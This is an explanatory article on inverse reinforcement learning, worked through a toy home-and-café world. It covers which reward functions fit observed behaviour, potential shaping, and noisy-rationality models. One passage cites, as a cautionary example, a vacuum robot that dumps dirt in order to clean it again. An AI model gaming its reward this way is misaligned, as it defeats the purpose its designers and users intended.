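# What behaviour that ignores the learner can and cannot reveal about a person's reward function

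## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover, and what does acting in isolation mean?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person wants from what they do. It represents what they want as a reward function, which gives a number to each state, action or transition according to how much the person values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Control engineers, economists and computer scientists have all worked on versions of the inverse problem, and all have found that people who want different things sometimes behave in exactly the same way, in which case no amount of observation can tell them apart.

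### A home and a café

A very small world is enough to show what the problem asks for. A person is either at home or in a café, and at each step can stay or move to the other place. Moves always succeed. These facts make up the *environment*: the states, the actions and the rules by which actions change states. No reward comes into it yet. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the word in much the same way, for a Markov decision process with the reward left out. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of choice over time; what happens next depends only on the present state and the action.)

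The reward function describes what the person cares about. Staying in the café is worth 1 per step, while staying at home, walking to the café and walking back are all worth 0. The person also cares somewhat less about later rewards than about immediate ones, and the *discount factor* measures by how much. Here it is 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later, 0.81 if it comes two steps later, and so on.

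A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that someone who follows the policy can expect from that state onwards. Somebody who sits in the café for ever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Somebody at home who walks over and then sits there gets nothing for the walk and 10 one step later, which makes 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving chance aside, the person has only four policies to choose from:

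| At home | In the café | Value at home | Value in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | stay | 9 | 10 |
| stay | stay | 0 | 10 |
| move | move | 0 | 0 |
| stay | move | 0 | 0 |

So the best policy is to go to the café and stay. Even a single lapse from it lowers the value. Idling at home for one step before setting out lowers the value there from 9 to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, a loss of 0.9. Leaving the café for one round trip lowers the value there from 10 to 8.1, a loss of 1.9.

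### Running the problem backwards

Suppose a watcher knows the environment and the discount factor but not the person's reward function. The watcher sees the person walk to the café and stay there, and wants to infer what the person values. Russell (1998) posed this kind of problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) formalised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They first characterised the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, so the ambiguity was apparent from the start.

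Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing an optimal controller. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s and have since built a parallel literature called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that their mathematics is closely related.

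If the goal is only to learn a person's skill, copying what they do can be enough, even if their reward function remains ambiguous. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) designed an algorithm that uses IRL to learn a skill from an expert. They showed that its final policy performs close to the expert's, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though the algorithm may never recover that function.

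Copying behaviour stops working when the surroundings change. If a library is added halfway between home and the café, the walk takes two moves, and the copied policy has no entry for the library. The reward function needs only a few more numbers, such as a reward of zero for everything the person does in the library. We can then calculate that the library has a value of 9 and home now has a value of 8.1, and that the person should keep walking. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise notes that even a slight change in the environment's rules can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

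In economics this is the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of the old rules will mispredict the new ones. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it. Records of how Danes buy cars at that tax rate are not enough to predict how they would buy at another. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and used that to compute what they would do under untried tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

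Sometimes the aim of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is to learn the reward function itself. A psychologist who watches a mouse in a maze, for example, wants to understand the mouse's motives rather than reproduce its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that whether the inferred preferences are the true ones matters for this purpose but does not necessarily matter for imitation.

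### The behavioural model and the compatible set

Inferring reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. If we see someone sit in a café for hours, we can conclude that they like it there only by assuming that people tend to do what they like. The *behavioural model* makes this assumption explicit by mapping each reward function to the policy that a person with that reward function would follow.

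The simplest behavioural model is perfect rationality, in which the person follows an optimal policy. A common alternative is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which the person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q). Q is the value of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the person favours the better option. In the café world, the Q-values already worked out are 9 for moving and 8.1 for staying when the person is at home, and 10 for staying and 8.1 for moving when the person is in the café. With β = 1, the person sets out from home with probability 71% and stays in the café with probability 87%. The person makes mistakes in both places, but less often in the café, where a mistake loses more value. The same reward function therefore gives a different policy under this model than under perfect rationality.

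IRL has to invert the map f from reward functions to policies, working back from the observed policy π to the reward function that produced it. The *compatible set* consists of every reward function R for which f(R) = π. (If several policies tie for best under perfect rationality, R is usually counted as compatible when π is one of them.) This set has many members, so the watcher can't tell from π alone which one is the person's reward function.

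A second person gets nothing out of the café but hates being at home. Every step that begins at home has a reward of −1, whatever the person does there, and every step that begins in the café has a reward of 0. The value of being in the café is then 0, and the value of being at home is −1, because it takes one step to leave. Staying at home for one more step would lower that to −1.9, and leaving the café would yield −0.9 instead of 0. This person's only optimal policy is therefore also to go to the café and stay there, so an observer who assumes perfect rationality cannot tell the person who hates being at home from the one who loves the café.

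A simple count makes it unsurprising that such twins exist. The café world has four policies without randomness, while a reward function in it is any list of four real numbers. Infinitely many lists have to share four policies. (The best-known recipe for turning one compatible reward function into another goes by the name of potential shaping.)

### Too little data, or a map that cannot be reversed

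A shortage of data is one of two things that can keep a watcher from recovering the reward function, and Cao and colleagues separate it from the inverse problem itself. To estimate a policy, the watcher counts how often the person takes each action in each state and divides by the number of visits to that state. With more visits, these fractions converge on the true probabilities. For the Boltzmann-rational person, who sets out from home 71% of the time, a hundred observations at home give an estimate with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, and ten thousand reduce the error to less than half a point.

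Watching for longer helps only if it includes the right places. The perfectly rational person reaches the café after one step and never goes home again, so a year of film would contain a single observation of what happens at home. Amin and Singh distinguish a learner who sees the full policy from one who sees only trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that actually occur. The learner who sees only trajectories would need to observe the person at home again, perhaps every morning. The Boltzmann-rational person is easier to learn from because they leave the café on 13% of steps and so keep returning home. Cao and colleagues show that under a closely related noisy model, a long enough record reveals the entire policy, provided the person can get from any state to any other.

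Even a watcher who knows the policy exactly cannot tell the café-lover from the house-hater. Every further day of film is equally probable under both reward functions, so it cannot favour either. Statisticians call this a failure of *identification*, as opposed to estimation. Rawat and Rust ask whether the map from underlying structure to policy is invertible, so that each policy comes from only one structure. They count the discount factor and the person's beliefs about the environment among the unknowns. Classical IRL treats both as known, and the map is still not invertible.

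Data that don't single out one reward function can still narrow the possibilities. A reward function is *identified up to* some class of changes if the data settle everything about it except those changes. For instance, someone who knows a reward function up to an added constant knows how much the person prefers one thing to another, but not how good the person's life is overall. The size of the class depends on the behavioural model and on what else the watcher knows. Watching the person for longer in the same environment will not shrink it.

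### Acting as if nobody were learning

Both people in the example go to the café for their own reasons, not to inform anybody. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use *demonstration by expert* for the assumption that the person acts optimally in isolation, as if no robot existed. The broader term *isolated demonstration* covers any behaviour that a person chooses for its own reward, without regard to what an observer learns from it.

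Acting in isolation is separate from acting rationally. A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes, but those mistakes aren't meant to tell the learner anything, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues class such noisy experts as variations on the same assumption. A person who knows they are being watched but behaves as usual is also still giving an isolated demonstration.

A person who wants to be understood behaves differently from one acting in isolation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to fetch coffee. The robot would learn little from watching a person make one cup efficiently. A helpful person would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare supplies are and what to do if the pot is left on the hot plate too long. The robot might ask what an unfamiliar button does, or try making coffee under guidance. Classical IRL does not account for any of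 this because it assumes the person is simply doing the task.

The house-hater could also teach the watcher. Saying "I can't stand the house" would resolve much of the watcher's uncertainty. Leaving the café for a round trip, just to make a point, would reduce the house-hater's reward by 0.9, and an isolated person never accepts that loss on purpose. The trip could be worth making only if the watcher learned from it and later used the lesson for the person's benefit. Researchers study this possibility with assistance games, in which person and machine share a reward that only the person knows.

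Isolated demonstrations are still worth using in practice because most records of behaviour consist of them. In the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The travellers were presumably trying to get somewhere, not to teach an algorithm their route preferences.

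Inferring a reward function from behaviour matters for machines meant to serve people because reward functions written by hand so easily go wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a textbook example, a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt and whose best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". IRL is meant to infer that purpose from what people do. In its most general form, as AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes it, a machine could learn human preferences from raw observations of human behaviour. A robot that sees people reach for coffee in the morning should want them to get what they value, which requires knowing what that is, but it should not start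 to want coffee itself. If it mistook the café-goer for a coffee-lover, it might start bringing coffee to the house, when the person goes to the café to get out of the house.

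## Which reward functions fit the same perfectly rational behaviour?

A watcher's task is easiest when the person never makes a mistake and the watcher knows their entire policy, including what they would do in places they hardly ever visit. As the café-lover and the house-hater showed, even this isn't enough to identify a single reward function. But the watcher can work out exactly which reward functions remain, because a perfectly rational person's policy implies a list of inequalities that their rewards must satisfy.

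### Ng and Russell's condition

The simplest version, from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gives each state one number, which the person receives as reward at every step that begins there. The café world therefore has two numbers, r_home and r_café. The house-hater fits this format, with −1 at home and 0 in the café. The café-lover doesn't quite fit, because they get 1 for sitting in the café and 0 for walking out of it, though both steps begin in the café. For now, we can use a simplified café-lover, who gets 1 for any step that begins in the café and 0 for any step that begins at home.

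As Amin and Singh restate the condition, a policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is the list of rewards, one per state, and γ is the discount factor. P_π is a table of probabilities for a person who follows π, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. P_a is the same table for a person who takes action a everywhere. I is the identity matrix, the table for a person who never changes state. The inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which adds up the expected discounted time that a person following π spends in each state. Multiplying it by R gives the value of each state under π. The left-hand side therefore compares, for each present state, the expected value of the next state under π with the expected value under a. If π's expected value is at least as high in every state and for every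 action a, π is optimal.

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the value of a single action, which is the reward of the present state plus the discounted value of the next state. The reward of the present state is the same for every action, so only the values of the next states affect the comparison. Only single departures from π need checking, because if taking one different action and then returning to π never raises the value in any state, no more complicated plan does either.

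With the café numbers, a person who starts at home spends one step there and then 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted steps in the café, so the value of home is r_home + 9r_café. The value of the café is 10r_café. At home the alternative to the observed policy is to stay, and in the café it is to leave. Either way the alternative leads home and the policy leads to the café, so both comparisons come to

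10r_café − (r_home + 9r_café) = r_café − r_home ≥ 0.

A perfect record of a perfectly rational person's behaviour therefore reveals only that the café is at least as good as home for that person. If both rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the possible pairs fill a square, and the policy rules out half of it. The remaining half includes (0, 0), because every choice is equally good when all rewards are zero. For the same reason, the zero reward fits any policy in any environment.

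Because the inequalities are linear, any average of two compatible reward functions is also compatible. Amin and Singh note that when rewards have upper and lower limits, the compatible set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Computers can search such sets efficiently. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) accordingly classes IRL as inverse optimisation, in which the solution is known and the objective is unknown.

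### Rescaling, constants and potentials

Some reward functions that fit the same behaviour differ in ways that no choice could reveal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the units, which Amin and Singh compare to counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same number to every reward gives the person a fixed extra amount whatever they do. On this view, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states represent the same preferences.

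Potential shaping is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. This usually requires rewards on transitions, since the addition depends on both ends of the step. Take the original café-lover, and set the potential to −10 in the café and 0 at home:

| Step | Old reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
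| stay in the café | 1 | 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 | 2 |
| go to the café | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 | −9 |
| leave the café | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 |
| stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the rewards in the last column, the best policy is still to go to the café and stay there, even though they seem to describe somebody who dreads the walk there and is delighted to leave. Staying in the café for ever is now worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so setting out from home is worth −9 + 0.9 × 20 = 9, as before, and staying at home for ever is still worth 0. Leaving the café for one round trip gives a reward of 10 at once and −9 on the way back. Its total value is 18.1, which is 1.9 less than staying put, the same loss as under the old rewards.

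The reason is that potentials cancel along a path. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Skalse and Abate prove by induction that after n steps the additions sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and sₙ the last. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy therefore gains 10 if it starts in the café and nothing if it starts at home, so the differences between policies stay the same. Adding a constant is a special case, since a potential of −10 in both places would add 1 to every step.

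The cancellation depends on the path never ending. A café-lover with exactly one step left would stay put under the old rewards, earning 1 rather than 0, but would walk out under the new ones, earning 10 rather than 2.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) is about reward shaping, the engineering practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learning algorithm towards its goal. It traces some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. Such a bug appears in the café world if an engineer adds a bonus of 3 for every walk to the café and changes nothing else. Sitting in the café is still worth 10, but walking out and back in for ever is now worth 14.2, so that becomes the best policy. A potential that adds the same 3 for arriving would also subtract 3.33 for leaving and 0.33 for each step of sitting, so walking back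 and forth would gain no advantage over sitting.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward function other than potential shaping, positive rescaling or adding a constant may make the best policy worse than some other one. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result by treating potential shaping as a gradient. The qualification about the environment matters because the watcher sees the person in one known environment, and a reward function that fits the behaviour there may not fit it elsewhere. The set of reward functions that fit in that one environment can be far larger than the set produced by shaping and rescaling.

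### What the rejected options were worth

Suppose a person at the café counter chooses among three drinks and always takes the first. They may value the three at (1, 0.9, −100), in which case the second is nearly as good and the third is something they are allergic to. Or they may value them at (1, −100, 0.9). Both lists make the first drink the only best choice, so a perfectly rational person behaves identically under both, every day, for as long as anyone cares to watch. No rescaling, constant or potential turns one list into the other. (If the person made occasional mistakes that were rarer the more they cost, the mistakes would give the allergy away.)

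Skalse and Abate fully describe this ambiguity in Theorem 47. They assume that the observed policy shows every optimal action in each state, and they ignore how often the person picks each of the tied actions. Two reward functions then produce the same observed policy exactly when they differ by what they call an optimality-preserving transformation. Such a transformation can give each state any new value. It then sets the reward of each optimal action so that the action achieves that value exactly, and gives every other action any reward that leaves it short of that value.

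This recipe can turn the café-lover's rewards into the house-hater's, using new values of −1 for home and 0 for the café. Going to the café must then earn −1, and staying there must earn 0. Staying at home may earn anything below −0.1, and leaving the café anything below 0.9. The house-hater's rewards for those two steps are −1 and 0, but −1,000 for each would also be allowed. The two people's rewards are not related by potential shaping, because although both people lose 0.9 by staying at home for a step, the café-lover loses 1.9 by making a needless round trip from the café and the house-hater loses only 0.9.

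The difference carries over to whole policies. Suppose a person starts at home and follows one of two bad policies, never moving or always moving. For the café-lover, both are worth 0. For the house-hater, never moving is worth −10 and always moving about −5.3, because a person who always moves spends at least half the time outside the house. The two people agree on the best policy but rank the others differently. Skalse and Abate's Proposition 49 shows that some pair of reward functions has the same optimal actions but ranks the remaining policies differently in any environment and for any discount factor.

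The proposition covers every environment except those with a single state and two actions. There, knowing which action is better is enough to rank all policies, because a policy is better the more often it takes that action. Some policies also reveal the full ranking in larger environments. If the person at the counter happily takes either of the first two drinks and never the third, then policies differ in value only through how often they choose the third. If every action is optimal in every state, all policies are equally good. Skalse and Abate regard such cases as marginal. They don't calculate how far apart two compatible reward functions can be in general, but they expect the distance to be large.

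They assume that a person shows every optimal action when there are ties, so someone who always goes to the café can't be indifferent. The café must be strictly better than home, which rules out the zero reward. But real people break ties by habit. Someone who likes both places equally may go to the café every morning simply because they went the day before, and the watcher cannot tell this person from one who would be miserable at home. All four policies are optimal for the indifferent person, but only one is optimal for the other. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 51 shows more generally that under any tie-breaking rule that sometimes conceals an optimal action, the policy does not even determine which policies are optimal.

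### Differences in notation and differences in taste

Amin and Singh propose a way to separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, the rules and the discount factor. For rewards on states, they show that this happens only when one function is a positive rescaling of the other plus a constant. (This excludes shaping with a potential that varies between states, because the shaped reward no longer assigns one number to each state.) The watcher's inability to choose between equivalent functions is called *representational unidentifiability*. Amin and Singh consider it superficial, since the functions are different notations for one set of incentives.

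Amin and Singh put the zero reward in the same category, for a slightly different reason. No experiment can rule out that a person is indifferent to every outcome, because an indifferent person may do anything, including exactly what someone with strong preferences would do. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference would therefore have to misjudge some people who do have preferences. For this reason, Amin and Singh count an algorithm as successful if it finds the right reward function, up to scaling and an added constant, whenever the person has any preferences.

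The remaining problem is *experimental unidentifiability*, where the observed behaviour fits two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in another environment. The two-place café world doesn't have this problem if each state has a single reward. Once the rewards are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, everyone who prefers the café has a reward of 0 for home and 1 for the café. But suppose we add a park within one step of both places, and the person can go to the café from anywhere and stay there. Going straight to the café and staying there then fits rewards for home, park and café of either (0, 0.9, 1) or (0.9, 0, 1). If the café were closed, a person at home with the first set of rewards would go to the park, while one with the second would stay at home.

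For rewards on transitions, potential shaping is harmless for predicting choices as long as the discount factor stays fixed, because it would not alter perfectly rational choices even if the environment's rules changed. It may not be harmless for judging how good the person's life is.

### Choosing one reward function anyway

Most early algorithms had to output a single reward function, so they needed a rule for choosing it. Ng and Russell called the existence of many fitting reward functions degeneracy, and proposed heuristics that favour the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This is the idea behind *maximum-margin* methods. One version maximises the sum, over all states, of the difference in value between the chosen action and the best alternative.

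In the two-place world with rewards on states, the gap is 0.9 × (r_café − r_home) in both states, so the sum is 1.8 × (r_café − r_home). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, maximising the sum gives 1 for the café and −1 for home. This means that the person likes the café and hates home as much as the limits allow, although the behaviour showed only which of the two they prefer. A common refinement subtracts a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, to favour simple explanations. With a penalty of 1.7 per unit, the answer stays the same. With a penalty of 1.9, the same behaviour gives zero for both places, which means that the person cares about neither.

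The margin is widest when every alternative is as bad as possible, so the method gives home and the park −1 each, as if the person found them equally bad. Amin and Singh object to selection rules in general because a second experiment can disprove the selected reward function without ruling out others in the compatible set. Suppose the person had to choose permanently between the park and a coin toss that leads to either the café or home. Under the selected rewards, the toss is the better option because the park is no better than home. A person with the rewards (0, 0.9, 1) would choose the park, and that choice would rule out the selected rewards.

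Maximum margin is still useful for reproducing behaviour. An agent that optimises the zero reward may do anything, whereas an agent that optimises a reward function with a clear margin will do what the person did. Abbeel and Ng narrowed the search in another way. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, so the algorithm has to find one weight per feature instead of one number per state. That assumption can exclude many reward functions, but the demonstrations would look the same if it were false.

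Bayesian methods replace the selection rule with a *prior*, which gives each reward function a probability before the observations begin. If a watcher thinks café-lovers are three times as common as house-haters, the odds are still three to one after a year of film, because both behave the same way. Those odds could be well founded if the watcher has interviewed a thousand people about their homes, but then the evidence for them comes from the interviews rather than the film.

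Some more recent algorithms estimate the whole set of feasible reward functions instead of choosing one. *Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, takes this approach and adapts the definition of the set to recorded data that cover only part of the environment. For the person at the counter, such a method would show that the first drink is worth more than the other two, but not which of those two, if either, is dangerous.

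## Does assuming noisy rationality identify the reward?

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about their reward function than one who never does, provided that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward. Under perfect rationality, the café-lover and the house-hater behave identically. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they still both set out from home 71% of the time. But a needless round trip loses the café-lover more reward, so the café-lover stays in the café on 87% of steps and the house-hater on only 71%. About a hundred observations in the café are enough to tell them apart.

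Assuming noisy rationality also makes the customer choosing among three drinks easier to understand. If the drinks are worth (1, 0.9, −100), a Boltzmann-rational customer takes the first 52% of the time and the second 48%, and almost never takes the third, so a watcher can tell that the third is the worst. In practice, though, the watcher can't learn how bad it is, because the customer would order it only about once in 10⁴⁴ visits, too rarely to distinguish −100 from −50. After a thousand visits with no orders of the third drink, the watcher can say with 95% confidence only that it is worth at least 5 less than the first.

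With unlimited data, though, the frequencies would reveal the exact size of every such gap, whereas perfectly rational choices would reveal only which option is best. The gaps still would not identify the reward function, because each is between two actions in the same state, and nothing in the frequencies connects one state's values to another's.

### Two models of a noisy person

A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where λ = 1/β is the *temperature*. The higher the temperature, the noisier the choices. Statisticians call this choice rule a logit and computer scientists call it a softmax. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) were the first to build an IRL method on it, and they treated departures from the best action as errors. The model is odd because Q is the value of an action followed by perfect behaviour, yet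 the person will be just as error-prone at the next step.

Ziebart and colleagues (2010) proposed a model without this inconsistency, called *maximum causal entropy*. The entropy of a choice measures how unpredictable it is. It is zero if the person always does the same thing and log 2, about 0.69, if they toss a coin between two actions. (Logarithms here are natural.) The person maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus λ times entropy, as if they valued some unpredictability for its own sake. The best policy is again a softmax with temperature λ, but over "soft" action values, which satisfy

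Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and the sum is over the actions available in s. With hard values, V(s) would be the largest Q(s,a).

Under this model at temperature 1, the café-lover sets out from home 67% of the time and stays in the café 84% of the time, slightly less than the 71% and 87% under Boltzmann rationality. Being in the café is worth 0.76 more than being at home, rather than 1 more, because the person's choices at home are closer to even and so receive a larger entropy bonus.

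The two models can also disagree about which action is most likely. Suppose one path leads to a square with a single café worth 1, another leads to a street with three cafés worth 0.8 each, and the outing ends after one visit. The Boltzmann-rational person favours the square, 54% to 46%, because the best café is there. Under maximum causal entropy, the street is worth 0.8 + log 3 = 1.90, and the person goes there 69% of the time. Skalse and Abate defend this kind of preference with the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. Someone who knows they sometimes miss connections may sensibly take the direct train, and the entropy term roughly captures that reasoning.

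### From choice frequencies back to rewards

Take any two actions a and b in the same state s. Their softmax probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels from the ratio, and taking logarithms gives

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

For the Boltzmann-rational café-lover, log(0.71/0.29) is 0.9 and log(0.87/0.13) is 1.9, which are the costs of the two mistakes. But adding 100 to both action values in a state would change neither the difference nor the probabilities. The same thing happens with the shaped reward from the last section:

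| Step | Action value, original reward | Action value, shaped reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to the café | 9 | 9 | 71% |
| stay at home | 8.1 | 8.1 | 29% |
| stay in the café | 10 | 20 | 87% |
| leave the café | 8.1 | 18.1 | 13% |

Both values in the café have risen by 10, and the person behaves exactly as before, mistakes included.

Cao and colleagues use this to describe every compatible reward function under maximum causal entropy. In that model the denominator of the softmax is exp(V(s)/λ), so the logarithm of a single probability gives

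λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Replacing Q(s,a) by r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The watcher knows the policy, the environment, the discount factor and, for now, the temperature, so the only unknown on the right side of the formula is V, the person's expected future satisfaction in each state. Every compatible reward function must have this form, with its own V. Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 also shows that if we choose an arbitrary number v(s) for each state and put v into the formula, the resulting reward function produces exactly the observed policy and has v as its value function.

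The proof must show that v is the new reward function's value function. The gap in a state is the true value function minus v, divided by λ. By the equations, the smallest gap is at least γ times an average of the gaps in the states that may come next. That average can't be below the smallest gap, so the smallest gap is at least γ times itself. With γ = 0.9, for example, no negative number is at least 0.9 times itself, so the smallest gap is not negative. The same argument in the state with the largest gap shows that the largest gap is not positive, so the gap is zero everywhere.

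Three choices of v for the café-lover's policy under maximum causal entropy show how different the results can look. Each pair lists home first and the café second:

| Step | Probability | Reward if v = (10.9, 11.7) | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (10.9, 21.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to the café | 67% | 0 | −0.41 | −9 |
| stay at home | 33% | 0 | −1.09 | 0 |
| stay in the café | 84% | 1 | −0.17 | 2 |
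| leave the café | 16% | 0 | −1.86 | 10 |

Setting v to (10.9, 11.7) gives back the café-lover's own reward function, and setting it to (10.9, 21.7) gives the shaped one. Setting v to zero makes each reward the logarithm of how often the person takes the action. A person with those rewards would have no reason to think ahead, since no state would be better than any other. Rawat and Rust use this reward function as a warning, because it fits any noisy behaviour perfectly and can be wrong about everything the person is working towards. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a constant value function, and so treat the person as short-sighted.

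Changing v changes the reward by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. So if the reward depends only on the state and action, shaping is the only ambiguity that remains under noisy rationality. Under perfect rationality, the actions the person avoids could also have any sufficiently low reward.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward function consists of |S||A| numbers. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, which leaves |S| of the reward's numbers undetermined. That is two of four in the café world, and a hundred of four hundred in a world with a hundred states and four actions. Adding actions reduces the undetermined share, but there is still one undetermined number per state.

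The Boltzmann-rational model also leaves v arbitrary. In this model, a state is worth as much as its best action, so the watcher divides each action's probability by that of the most frequent action before taking the logarithm. The rest of the formula stays the same.

Most of these results assumed finitely many states and actions, which excludes continuous quantities such as a car's position and speed. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to Borel spaces, a very general class that includes continuous spaces. The noisy policy there has the same exponential form, so the free numbers become a free function over all the states.

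Their paper also proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They measure that error by the curvature of the fitting criterion. If a change in the weights would not alter the policy, the criterion is flat in that direction and error there is counted as zero. The guarantee therefore covers the part of the reward that affects behaviour. They also show that if the candidate rewards are just temperature times log-probability, a standard form of IRL is equivalent to fitting the policy directly, so the learner in effect copies the person.

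### Rewards that depend on how things turn out

Rewards may also depend on where an action leads. Suppose that on a stormy day, a person who sets out for the café gets there three times in four and otherwise has to return home. One person gets a reward of 0 either way. Another gets 1 for arriving and −3 for having to turn back, which averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0. Since both have to choose before they know how the walk will end, they choose alike, and even years of watching their choices on stormy days would not reveal that one of them dreads turning back.

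Skalse and Abate call this kind of change S′-redistribution, or *next-state redistribution*. It moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each action in each state the same. It can also assign any reward to a transition that never occurs, such as walking to the café in fair weather and ending up at home.

By their Theorem 45, two reward functions give the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Theorem 46 is the same result for maximum causal entropy. Both hold for every environment, discount factor and temperature. Cao and colleagues' rewards depend only on the state and action, so they are already averaged over next states and redistribution cannot change them. With a reward for every combination of state, action and next state, the fair-weather café world has eight numbers instead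 of four. The policy still gives only two constraints, so six numbers stay free, four of them for transitions that cannot happen.

Neither change affects how the reward function ranks policies in the environment where the person acted. So if the noise has the assumed form, noisy behaviour, unlike perfectly rational behaviour, determines the whole ranking there.

### Strong preferences or careful choices

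So far the watcher has known the temperature. In both models, however, the probabilities depend only on Q/λ, so multiplying every reward and the temperature by 10 changes none of them. Someone who gets 10 per step in the café at temperature 10 behaves exactly like someone who gets 1 at temperature 1, because the extra noise in their choices offsets the larger reward.

Suppose another Boltzmann-rational customer sets out from home 86% of the time and stays in the café 98% of the time. The log ratios are twice the café-lover's, so this customer may like the café twice as much, or like it equally and be half as noisy. The difference may not matter for predicting one person's choices, and Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann model with the wrong temperature still recovers the right ranking of policies. But it matters when weighing two people's interests against each other. If only one seat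 is left in the café, we can't tell from choice frequencies which customer would mind losing it more.

The temperature also affects how long the watcher must observe. At temperature 1, the watcher needs about 600 observations at home to measure the café-lover's gap of 0.9 with a standard error of 10%. At temperature 100, the person sets out on 50.2% of occasions, and the same precision takes about five million observations. Very careful people are also hard to learn from, because they rarely make mistakes. At temperature 0.1, a Boltzmann-rational café-lover would leave the café about once in 180 million steps.

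### The economists' version

Economists derived the same formulas without assuming that people make mistakes. In Daniel McFadden's (1973) model of one-off choices, each option has an extra value, or shock, that the person knows and the observer does not. In 1987 John Rust, who co-wrote the survey, extended the idea to sequences of choices, which became the field of dynamic discrete choice. In these models, someone who stays at home one morning may have a cold or a letter to write. People always take the best action given their private shocks, and their choices only look random to the observer. Rawat and Rust explain that the model also needs the shocks to fit real data, since without them it would predict that everybody in the same state does the same thing.

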